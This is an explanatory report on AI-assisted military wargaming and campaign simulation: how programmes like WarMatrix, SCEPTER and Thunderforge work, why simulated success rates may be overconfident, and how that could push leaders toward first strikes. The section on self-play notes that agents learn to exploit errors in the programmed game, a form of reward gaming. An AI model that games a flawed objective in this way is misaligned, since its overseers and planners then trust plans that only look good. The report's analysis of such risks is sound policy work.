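# AI-assisted wargaming and the risk of overconfident pre-emptive strikes

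## What AI-assisted wargaming is and what an overconfident strike would be

AI-assisted wargaming is the use of artificial intelligence to play, run or judge imagined conflicts, usually so that officers and officials can compare plans before committing to one. Wargaming dates from the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for a map game, and most armed forces have since used it in some form for training and planning. AI mainly increases the number of plans that can be compared, because software can generate and score thousands in minutes while a human staff works through a handful. The worry is that the software could present a plan of attack as decisive when the plan is not, and so lead a government to strike first.

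Suppose a head of government in a crisis hears from her staff that a computer has simulated several thousand plans for a first strike, and that the best one succeeds in 85% of runs. Each run plays out the simulated conflict once, with chance events (a missile failing, a radar being off) drawn afresh. The 85% means that the attacker met the software's definition of success in 85 of every 100 runs of this plan. How well that figure predicts a real war depends on how closely the simulated forces and enemy resemble the real ones. The figure also tends to be too high because the plan was chosen for having the best score among many, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

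### Wargames, simulations and plans

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame by its players, who make decisions within a scenario and then face new decisions as the consequences unfold. A wargame mainly produces knowledge about how people decide. Players facing the same opening will choose differently, so no game repeats exactly, and the handbook warns that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes wargames as a way to draw out human judgment under pressure, and therefore places great importance on the debrief, where players explain what they were thinking.

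A campaign simulation is a computer model that works out the course of a conflict from stated forces, plans and rules, without any players. Given the number of missiles, their accuracy and the hardness of the shelters, it calculates the losses on each side. A figure like 85% comes from this kind of model. Security scholars use a similar method called campaign analysis, which *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman, 2021) divides into six steps: selecting a question, developing a scenario, building a model, assigning values to its inputs, varying those values to see how much the results change (sensitivity analysis), and presenting the results.

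Operational planning is the staff work that produces an order stating which units move, where, when and with what supplies. It can use wargames and simulations but requires neither.

People confuse these activities partly because of the official vocabulary. NATO's definition, which the British handbook cites and then sets aside, describes a wargame as a simulation of a military operation and leaves out the players' decisions. A United States joint definition of 2006, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces, also begins with the word "simulation", and the school adds that readers now usually take the rules to be computer code. Planners also use "wargaming" to mean one stage of planning, in which the staff plays each candidate course of action (a plan in outline) against what it expects the enemy to do. Even there the methods vary. Eikmeier (2015), who taught at the US Army Command and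 General Staff College, compared the operational and tactical versions to waffle and pancake batter. All of these activities can also happen in one room, with players making choices, a simulation computing the results and a plan under consideration.

The confusion matters because it can make a plan seem better tested than it was. "We wargamed it" suggests that a thinking opponent tried hard to beat the plan, when a program may only have run it against a script.

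### How AI enters

The oldest arrangement keeps a conventional simulation, built from rules or physics, and uses AI to choose which plans to run through it. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It places up to 16 platoons in 14 possible locations on Rådmansö, a peninsula north of Stockholm, to stop an advancing enemy battalion. If every platoon counts as distinct, even this small battle allows 14<sup>16</sup> placements, or about two quintillion. That is too many to test, so the program samples some, keeps those that work and looks for better ones among similar placements.

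In self-play, an agent (a program that chooses moves) plays against copies of itself, and after each game the training procedure makes the moves that led to a win a little more likely next time. Nobody has to write down what a good plan looks like. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the appeal of such systems is that they can find strategies no human would consider, if only because no human has time to play millions of games. The same feature carries a risk, because the agent learns to win the game as programmed. If the game underestimates air defences, an agent that exploits the error will appear to have found an excellent strategy.

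The newest form uses large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, as players, advisers or umpires. As players, they write a government's moves. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who set such models against one another in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), notes that they can play thousands of games, while comparable experiments with people would be prohibitively expensive. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. As advisers, the models help a human team think through what the adversary might do. As umpires, they decide what results from the players' moves, a task called adjudication. A few seminars at the US Army War College used them to speed this up in the 2026 academic year, according to its journal War Room (2026). *Shall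 We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and sorts them by how much creative freedom players and umpires had.

That freedom affects how far a reported success rate can be trusted. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) took 378 player actions from nine scripted games and held the dice rolls fixed, so that only the umpire's ruling could change whether an action succeeded. Running the same language model a second time changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when the model could adjust a target number set by the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the target on its own judgement. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. The overall success rate can therefore stay nearly the same even when individual rulings change.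 The study is a preprint on a single exercise, and it measures how much rulings vary without establishing which are right.

### From a list of plans to a briefing

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how a complete system might work. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. The paper presents a design, with no results from a working system. The Swedish program covers a smaller problem but runs, so it can supply the detail at each stage.

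The process starts with a picture of the situation. In the Korean design, a language model extracts the mission from the written order, while other models combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a map of enemy positions. If sensors haven't found an enemy unit, a generative model estimates its location from enemy doctrine and the terrain. Solid lines on the map mark units that sensors have found, and dashed lines mark estimates.

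Then the system generates plans. Park and colleagues believe that current AI can produce all possible options, but the Swedish calculation makes this hard to believe unless the list is coarse. Schubert and colleagues' program starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities. It makes new ones by moving a single platoon or combining two good placements, and discards the worst placement each time it adds one. With ten platoons, it assesses about 4,500 placements, and a search takes under eight minutes on average on twelve processor cores.

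Both systems also simplify the opponent. The Korean design tests every friendly plan against only the most likely enemy plan, which the same AI model may have generated. In the Swedish program, the enemy platoons follow fixed routes whatever happens to them, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. The defenders, however, try a range of onward moves after winning a fight, and the simulation continues with the best one. These simplifications are reasonable in a research prototype but would be serious flaws in a tool for judging a first strike, because only one side can adapt.

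Scoring reduces each simulated battle to a number. The Swedish score is

score = 1.1 × (enemy strength left) − 0.2 × (own strength left),

and lower is better, with anything below zero counting as a win. The weights are choices. These make a unit of surviving enemy strength count five and a half times as much as a unit of one's own, which suits a battalion told to hold a road at all costs. A commander who had to fight again the next day might want other weights, and might then get another winner. The inputs to the score deserve the same scrutiny, since the losses in each fight come from standard US Army tables that give typical results for typical force ratios.

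The next steps are to rank the plans and brief the commander. Park and colleagues have the system select the plan most likely to succeed and show the commander its expected losses, its reliability and the reasons for its rank. The Swedish researchers thought that a single recommendation would let the commander only accept or reject it, so their program groups similar placements and displays the ten best groups as coloured circles, blue for winning and red for losing. With seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups contained a winning placement, which a single recommendation would have hidden. The circles show each group's rank, size, value and average placement, but a commander who looks only at them will not see that the method fixes the enemy's routes and leaves out weather. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) is similarly concerned that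 AI gives planning staffs in general plausible products that obscure where somebody still has to exercise judgement.

### The vocabulary of striking first

A pre-emptive strike is an attack made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. A preventive strike is made in the expectation that the other side will become more threatening later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A disarming strike, which a government could launch for either reason, is a first strike meant to destroy the opponent's means of retaliation, such as a simultaneous attack on all of a rival's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports.

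The main obstacle to a disarming strike is a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines on patrol are the standard example. Escalation is a move to a more intense or wider use of threats or force, as when two navies that have been sinking each other's ships begin to bomb each other's home ports. A simulated strike plan can go wrong by failing to account for some of the weapons that would survive, or by assuming that the other side will stop fighting at the planned point.

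### What an 85% chance should mean

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose a system gives each of 100 plans an 85% chance of success. If it is well calibrated, about 85 of them should succeed. If the plans succeed or fail independently, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.6, so any count from 78 to 92 would be unremarkable. If only 60 succeed, the system is overconfident, because its stated probability is 25 points higher than the actual success rate.

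Running the simulation more often does not fix this. After 10,000 runs of one plan, the statistical margin on the 85% is about 0.7 points either way, and a briefing could accurately report that margin. But suppose the software assumes that the enemy's mobile missile launchers stay in their garages for the first hour, when in fact half of them would have left. The plan's real chance of success might be 40%, yet a million more runs would still give 85%, with an even smaller margin. The gap between 85% and 40% is model error, the difference between a simulation's result and what would happen, and the statistical margin does not include it.

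The result of a single strike is weak evidence of whether such an estimate was sound. A leader who acted on a correct 85% estimate and lost was unlucky rather than overconfident, since such a plan fails 15 times in 100, while a leader who was told "85%" when the right figure was 50% was overconfident even if the strike succeeded. One failure is only about 3.3 times as likely if the right figure is 50% as if it is 85% (0.50 against 0.15), and one success favours the higher figure by only 1.7 to 1. Weather forecasters learn their calibration from thousands of forecasts, but governments launch too few first strikes to learn the same way. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and that a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. He concludes that the usual tests of an AI system's reliability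 help least when its output is a plan or a prediction. An 85% estimate may still be right, but the support for it has to come from something other than a record of past strikes.

### The chain that has to hold

In this report, an overconfident strike is one that decision-makers launch in a crisis because they believe an inflated estimate of its chances of success, when they would not have launched it with an accurate estimate.

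The harm an inflated estimate does depends partly on whether the person using the software believes it. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, considers decision-support systems, software that offers recommendations, predictions or assessments while a person makes the final choice. The familiar danger with such tools is automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that should have raised doubts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces this bias to the relief from mental work that makes the tools attractive. But a general who has watched the software misjudge three exercises may mentally cut its 85% estimate to 50%, so that the inflation does no harm.

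Even when leaders believe an estimate, it doesn't always change their decision. An 85% chance of success won't sway a leader who would never attack a nuclear-armed state at those odds, or one who is certain that enemy missiles will launch within the hour and means to fire first at any odds. The estimate matters to a leader who would, say, strike at 80% but hold back at 60%. It is hard to know how many leaders in real crises are in that position. Rautenbach expects shorter decision times to magnify the biases of people who use these tools, so a crisis that makes the estimate decisive may also make it harder for leaders to doubt.

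Military staffs overestimated their odds of victory long before they had computers. The case against AI wargaming therefore succeeds only if the software makes some step in this chain more likely than it would be if officers planned without it.

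## How armed forces use AI to simulate and plan campaigns

The staff that simulated thousands of strike plans and found one with an 85% success rate is imaginary, but American programmes have built or commissioned most of the tools it would need. The Air Force has used software to calculate the results of battles in a large wargame. US Indo-Pacific Command has tried AI tools for assessing war plans, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has paid for programs that search for plans nobody has thought of. Public descriptions of these programmes cover planning, wargaming and the design of future forces, and none mentions a first strike.

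### WarMatrix and the GE 26 wargame

A big Air Force wargame has traditionally produced one result. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports a speech in which Thomas Lawhead, a senior strategy official in the service, described how these games have worked. Staff spend six months to a year preparing the two sides, and play can last for weeks. After each move, people around a table decide who won and what forces each side has left. Lawhead called the outcome a "Monte Carlo" of one. The term usually refers to running a simulation many times, which is hardly practical with a game that takes months to prepare.

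The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, its AI-enabled wargaming system, operationally in the GE 26 wargame, which ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. According to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, more than 150 people took part over two weeks, including leaders of Pacific Air Forces and planners from allied countries. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the simulated war.

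*WarMatrix*, a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides from 2026, describes the first version of a wargaming system in which people plan the moves and software calculates much of what follows. The system draws on a database of 22,000 platforms, accepts a commander's intent in ordinary language, and checks whether an intended move is physically feasible. When forces meet, it uses AFSIM, an established military simulation framework, to calculate the result. It also logs events so that analysts can trace an outcome to its causes.

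Official accounts differ on how much the human umpires still decided. In January Lawhead spoke of adjudicating virtually "instead of humans doing it", and the slides list "100% Engagement Adjudication", while the press release describes human judgement as central to both planning and adjudication. The accounts are compatible if the software settled each exchange of fire and people ruled on the wider consequences, such as whether an ally would close its bases after an attack, but none of them specifies how the work was divided. This matters to anyone relying on the results, because an umpire may notice an absurd simulated loss that a program would produce every time from a bad assumption.

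The AI in this first version also seems to have been fairly modest. AFSIM is a conventional simulation. The slides include a component that generates courses of action with game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, as in self-play), but only in the overall design and on the development roadmap, not in the list of first-version functions. GE 26 is therefore good evidence that the Air Force lets software compute battle results in a major game, but it provides little evidence of how well AI writes plans.

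GE 26 informed the service's leaders about future concepts, capabilities and force design, meaning what kinds of forces to build. The Air Force also wants to simulate imminent missions. Lawhead said that squadrons currently cannot simulate "tonight's mission" together with other squadrons, and that WarMatrix would let them. In August 2026 Code Metal, which built WarMatrix with the Air Force, announced an $80 million contract to develop it. Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* reports the company's claim that users will develop and adapt courses of action "in hours rather than months", including for operational planning. Errors become more dangerous as the software moves from force design to operations. An over-optimistic missile model in a force-design study leads to a poor purchase that later studies may correct, but in a crisis there may be no time to correct the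 error.

According to the slides, WarMatrix cuts the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80%. The slides list the old duration of a wargame as 12 to 18 months, so such a cut would leave about two and a half to five and a half months, far more than "hours". The figure measures only time, and the slides contain no comparison of the software's results with real operations or with what experienced umpires would have ruled.

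### Simulating faster than real time

In November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for technology that could run as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision or input, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) describes the goal as simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. These are different requirements. At 10,000 times real time, one day of war takes 8.6 seconds to simulate, but running 10,000 such days one after another would still take 24 hours. A commander who wanted 10,000 runs per decision would therefore also need many computers running in parallel. Both figures describe what the Air Force wanted, and neither appears in its account of GE 26.

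DARPA claims similar speeds for SCEPTER, a research programme that develops software to find "novel and surprising" courses of action. DARPA's *SCEPTER* gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents (simulated units that choose their own actions). Simulating a 30-day campaign would then take between about 26 seconds and just over four minutes.

The speed comes from simplification. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes how the three contractors approached it. Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with rules of thumb from human experts. Parallax had experts draw flowcharts of possible events and responses, one with almost a thousand events, and let an algorithm explore the paths. BAE Systems engineers run a detailed military simulator many times, and AI uses the recorded results to build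 a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way and needs far less computing power. Marco Pravia, a scientist at BAE, acknowledged that human experts have to judge whether the simpler model has lost only trivial details.

DARPA's safeguard is to send a few of the best-performing plans back to trusted, detailed simulators and to human reviewers. This should catch mistakes that the simplification introduced. If the fast model leaves out the time that bombers need to refuel, a plan that depends on the omission ought to fail in the detailed one. The check is much weaker against mistakes that both models share, such as a wrong count of the enemy's missile launchers. It also can't recover good plans that the fast model undervalued, since those never reach the reviewers.

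Aaron Kofford, the programme's manager, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that planners would look at the outputs and report whether they were useful. Such review has limits, since a planner can find an idea useful because it is new, without being able to tell whether it would work. Kofford described the project at that time as still at the "can this possibly work?" stage. DARPA now presents the speeds as achieved, but its description of the programme includes no results on the quality of the plans.

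### Ender's Foundry and the 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon made simulation one of seven priority projects in a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, named the project Ender's Foundry, apparently after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real war while believing that he is playing a simulation. Its stated purpose is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and to create feedback loops between simulation, development and operations. A companion project, Agent Network, covers AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

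The strategy tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives commanders a reason to use AI in their wargames even if a game doesn't need it.

The strategy called for first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the status of the projects. DARPA was still collecting proposals until 9 July 2026 for the programme that carries out Ender's Foundry, which it describes in *DISCORD*. The work will take 24 months, in two phases, according to DARPA (2026), so the programme cannot finish before the second half of 2028.

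Unlike a wargame, DISCORD would combine simulation with live sensor data, so that its suggested tactics change as the battle does. DARPA wants it to offer commanders a portfolio of distinct strategies rather than a single best one, much as the Swedish program showed ten groups of placements. A portfolio helps a commander who suspects that the top-ranked plan exploits a flaw in the model, but it is less useful if every plan relies on the same flawed estimate of the enemy.

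### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is meant for work closer to that of a headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. Defense One (2025) reported that it would go to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which write the plans for a war with China or Russia. It would help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre, and carry out "strategic assessment".

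Thunderforge is designed to combine language models with simulations. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes a version in which several AI agents criticise a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. Used this way, the software could reduce overconfidence, because it looks for faults in the plan. Indo-Pacific Command tested some of its functions in June 2025. The test took place during Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), which quotes a command official as saying that Thunderforge would also use simulation to assess courses of action.

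Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that using AI to run thousands of scenarios in parallel will help American forces probe for enemy weaknesses and "distinguish threat from bluff". Making that distinction is the central problem of a crisis, and the answer is much harder to check than a missile's range because it depends on what a foreign leader intends. Scale AI sells such systems, and the passage supports its claim with an analogy to chess, not test results.

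Planning teams using AI agents completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, according to a Breaking Defense report of October 2026, which Newsroom America summarises in an item filed under Thunderforge. Mission analysis is the early stage of planning, when a staff works out what its orders require. The summary gives no figure for the quality of the analysis.

### Chinese programmes

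The American strategy justifies Ender's Foundry by the need to stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", but its unclassified text does not name China or describe any foreign system. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, a list of recent stories from the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, includes an article titled *China's Intelligent Wargaming Standards, Explained in Plain Language*. The title suggests that China has or is drafting standards for AI in wargames, but it does not establish which tools Chinese commanders use or whether any simulation informs plans for a war over Taiwan.

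### Targets and plans in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, offers evidence of AI use in combat, nearly all of it about finding and ranking targets. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence reports, surveillance footage and other battlefield data on one map. The system includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used Maven and Claude together to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

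Accounts of what Claude itself did are less consistent. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* describes the model as recommending targets and weapons, with a human making the final decision. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source with direct knowledge of the model's military use said that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting. Both accounts could be true of different users or stages, but they imply different risks. Officers may miss a reason for doubt if a summary is poor, and a tired officer may approve a recommendation too readily.

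Besides choosing targets, campaign planners must decide what the attacks are supposed to achieve, in what order to make them, and what to do if the enemy fights on. There is little public evidence of AI being used for these decisions. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help the military "war-game out scenarios" to minimise casualties and choose effective weapons. They were describing what the technology can do, and the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI in Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said more specifically that AI helped to plan potential strikes and had cut the work from days to hours. Neither statement shows that a program simulated the whole campaign or predicted how it would end.

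The evidence that a simulation influenced the decision to go to war is even weaker, and neither CBS News nor GZERO Media reports that one did. WarMatrix is an unlikely influence because the Air Force moved it from development into operational use during a two-week game in March, after the war had begun. Thunderforge's initial rollout was for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, while Central Command ran the war. A classified tool or an older campaign simulation could still have played some part, but without reports of that, the Iran war cannot serve as an example of a government that attacked because software predicted success.

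Target selection and campaign simulation may not stay so separate. The WarMatrix slides list Maven among the tools the system brings together and Central Command in its community of interest. A combined system could pass newly proposed targets straight into a simulation of the next week's fighting. Any error in the target data would then enter the forecast.

### The strike at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. GZERO Media reports that the US military thought it was hitting a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that investigations found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Some Democrats in Congress asked for an inquiry into whether Maven played a part. CBS News could not verify whether Claude systems were used in the strike.

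These accounts neither establish nor rule out a role for AI. Old intelligence can mislead an analyst using paper files as easily as a program using a database. To find out whether software contributed, investigators would need to know how the school got onto the target list, whether any system flagged the age of the information, and what the person approving the strike saw.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

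The campaign coincided with a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and for a time Claude was the only large language model running on the department's classified systems. The company's terms required humans to make any decisions on military targets. The January strategy, by contrast, called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts.

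In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within six months. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation for protected speech. The military kept using Claude in Iran because contractors expected its removal to take months. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

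The model inside a simulation or planning tool can therefore change while the tool keeps its name. Officers who learned over several exercises when to distrust one model's advice would have to learn this again for its replacement. The strategy's 30-day target for new models would give them little time to do so.

### What reaches political leaders

According to the public record, findings from GE 26, which concerned future forces, went to the Secretary of the Air Force, a civilian appointee, and the Chief of Staff, the service's top officer. A plan for an actual war goes instead from the regional commander to the Secretary of Defense and the President, with advice from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A simulated success rate could be introduced at any of those stages, in a briefing slide or a general's advice.

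The contents of such a slide are not public. War plans and the best estimates of enemy forces are secret, and the AI strategy has a classified annex. The Air Force intends to put WarMatrix on classified networks in 2027 and 2028. The official descriptions of WarMatrix, SCEPTER and DISCORD do not specify whether a political leader would see a range of outcomes or a single figure, or whether the leader would learn how many plans the software had tried and rejected.

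Project Grant, also part of the strategy, bears more directly on political decisions. It is supposed to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Deterrence depends on what a rival government believes and will risk, so software for this would have to model leaders as well as weapons. The strategy describes the project in only one sentence and does not specify who would interpret the results.

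## The view that AI wargaming makes striking first more likely

A leader considering a first strike has to judge how likely it is to succeed and how likely the other side is to attack if she waits. Critics of AI wargaming fear that it will raise both estimates, because a simulated plan may look better than it is and an opponent with similar software may seem more dangerous than he is. Many of these critics also expect faster planning to leave leaders less time to question their judgments.

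### The trusted adviser

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gave an early version of the warning. RAND, an American research institute, had held three workshops in May and June 2017 where nuclear-security professionals and AI researchers considered how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Among other cases, they discussed an AI system that advises leaders on escalation but has no connection to the missiles. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 such a system might play parts of a military wargame better than any person, and that commanders would then probably trust its suggestions at least as much as those of human advisers. They worried that this trust would be misplaced, because a nuclear crisis is far harder than a game and there has never been a nuclear exchange from which a system could learn.

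Misplaced trust could lead to a first strike in more than one way. Geist and Lohn suggest that a government confident that it could predict escalation might risk provocative acts that uncertainty would have ruled out. For example, it might sink a rival's patrol ship because its software forecasts nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. They also consider a government that thinks it can fool the other side's AI. If its planners believed they had found a pattern of missile launches that the enemy's software would classify as harmless, a surprise attack would seem less likely to provoke retaliation. Even a country that did not use AI in its own planning could become overconfident in this way.

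All this is expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. Some people at the workshops were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. The split seemed to follow age, which led Geist and Lohn to expect more acceptance by 2040. They also thought the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have given too little weight to the view that AI will change little.

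Syed Ali Abbas (2026), a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, applies a similar argument to systems that armed forces already use. He argues that deterrence works partly because leaders cannot tell how a war would go. AI turns fragmentary intelligence into rankings and probabilities, which are easier to use but can hide the uncertainty behind them, so leaders may feel surer than they should and accept more risk. The problem is worst in forecasts of the enemy's response. Software may estimate fairly well how many runways a missile salvo would close. A forecast that the enemy has a 70% chance of backing down looks similar on a briefing slide, but it depends on what a few people will decide under attack. Abbas offers no case in which this has led to a strike. Part of his evidence comes from experiments with language models, and he acknowledges that these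 do not prove that AI will cause escalation.

Military doctrine may add to the pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, argues that armed forces now have a critical need to act "effectively and decisively first", and that superiority in AI will be a key to doing so. He is writing about acting first within a war, but an officer trained to value the first move might bring the same preference to a crisis. The same article warns against relying too much on AI-generated plans and on numbers in general. It cites Wayne Hughes, a writer on naval tactics, who observed that people consistently overestimate how effective weapons will be before they are used in a conflict. A simulation that takes its missile accuracy from peacetime tests would therefore tend to be too optimistic.

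Some scholars think such fears go beyond the evidence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about the subject, especially among technologists. Her example is the idea that the prospect of a rival building superintelligent AI could create an opening for a disarming preventive strike. In that argument, the rival's AI is the reason to attack. The more modest warning about wargaming requires only that software distort a leader's estimate of the odds in a crisis that began for some other reason.

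### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides could end up fighting although both would rather not. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knowing that the other is afraid gives him more reason to think so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Between nuclear powers, this fear is strongest when firing first gives a large advantage, because a side that expects an attack then loses a great deal by waiting.

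Some simple arithmetic shows where a simulated success rate enters this reasoning. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that a first strike would succeed, and let S, F and W be the values she puts on a successful strike, a failed strike and waiting. Striking has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. This is better than waiting when

p > (W − F) / (S − F).

Suppose continued peace has a value of 0, a successful strike −10, since even success would kill people and make enemies, and a failed strike −100. If she waits, the other side attacks first with probability q, an outcome valued at −90, so the value of waiting is W = −90q. The chance of success needed to justify a strike is then (100 − 90q)/90, or about 1.11 − q. Each percentage point increase in the chance of being attacked lowers this threshold by one percentage point.

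| Chance that the other side attacks first (q) | Value of waiting (W) | Success rate needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.01 (impossible) |
| 0.3 | −27 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −45 | 0.61 |

At q = 0.1 no estimate can justify a strike, because even a certain success has a value of −10, while waiting has an expected value of −9. An inflated success rate would do no harm in such a calm period. At q = 0.3, a p of 85% in a briefing makes striking look better than waiting. If the right figure is 60%, striking is a bad mistake, because its expected value is −46, compared with −27 for waiting. With these values, reporting 85% instead of 60% changes the decision whenever q is between about 0.26 and 0.51. Below that range the leader would wait whichever figure she was given, and above it she would strike.

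The opponent's software can also affect q. Suppose the opponent has the same values and faces the same choice. If his generals give their own first strike a 50% chance of success, he should attack only if he thinks the chance of being attacked is above 61%. If a new simulation raises their estimate to 85%, he should attack if he thinks the chance of being attacked is above 26%. A leader who learns that he has bought such a system therefore has a reason to raise her own q, even if she has never seen its output and thinks it worthless, as long as he believes it. He can reason in the same way about her, so each increase in one side's fear of attack gives the other side reason to be more afraid.

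Geist and Lohn also argue that a system for finding missile launchers can be destabilising even if it only seems capable. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), an article about their paper, gives the example of a system that combines drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary's weapons. An adversary who believed such a system worked might fear losing the ability to retaliate, and would look for a way to restore it "by whatever means necessary".

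The spiral has a limit, because even at q = 1, when the leader is certain that the other side will attack, the formula justifies a strike only if its chance of success is above 11%. Against an opponent with a second-strike force, an accurate estimate of a disarming strike's chance of success could well be lower, and the strike would then be unjustified however likely an attack seemed. The danger is greatest when software persuades leaders that they can destroy that force. It is smaller if each side knows that the other's leaders distrust their own simulations, but governments rarely know this about each other.

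The formula also leaves out much of what leaders consider. It does not distinguish between truly pre-emptive strikes, which many lawyers accept as lawful self-defence, and preventive ones, which far fewer would accept. A leader may also think it wrong to kill thousands of people based on a probability, whatever the expected values. Allies may refuse the use of their bases or threaten to leave the alliance.

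Perhaps the most important omission is that leaders have more than two options. They can call the other leader, ask a third country to mediate, send submarines to sea, or wait six hours for better intelligence and decide again. Some of these steps would lower q. Other steps, such as dispersing nuclear bombers, protect a country's own forces but may look to the other side like preparations for an attack. If a tool ranks only strike plans, leaders may see waiting as doing nothing.

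### The argument from speed

Schelling's householder might put down his gun if he had ten minutes to talk. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, applies Schelling's ideas on crises to AI and argues that greater speed, shorter decision times, disinformation and vulnerable networks make accidents more likely. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once intelligent machines are involved. The warning about first strikes doesn't depend on that stronger claim, because the old theory of reciprocal fear describes the danger well enough.

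A fictional scenario published by NDU Press (2018), at the US National Defense University, illustrates how a fast AI system might turn an accident into a crisis, though not how likely that is. In the scenario, China has connected an AI strategic adviser called AMAS directly to its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems, which raise their own readiness whenever AMAS recommends it. Early one morning in May 2024, a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese vessel carrying classified sensors and weapons, and the Chinese vessel sinks. Ten minutes later an American carrier group enters the region, while Vietnamese forces are preparing for a ground exercise. None of the systems connected to AMAS can kill anyone, but foreign observers could see China preparing for war within minutes of the collision.

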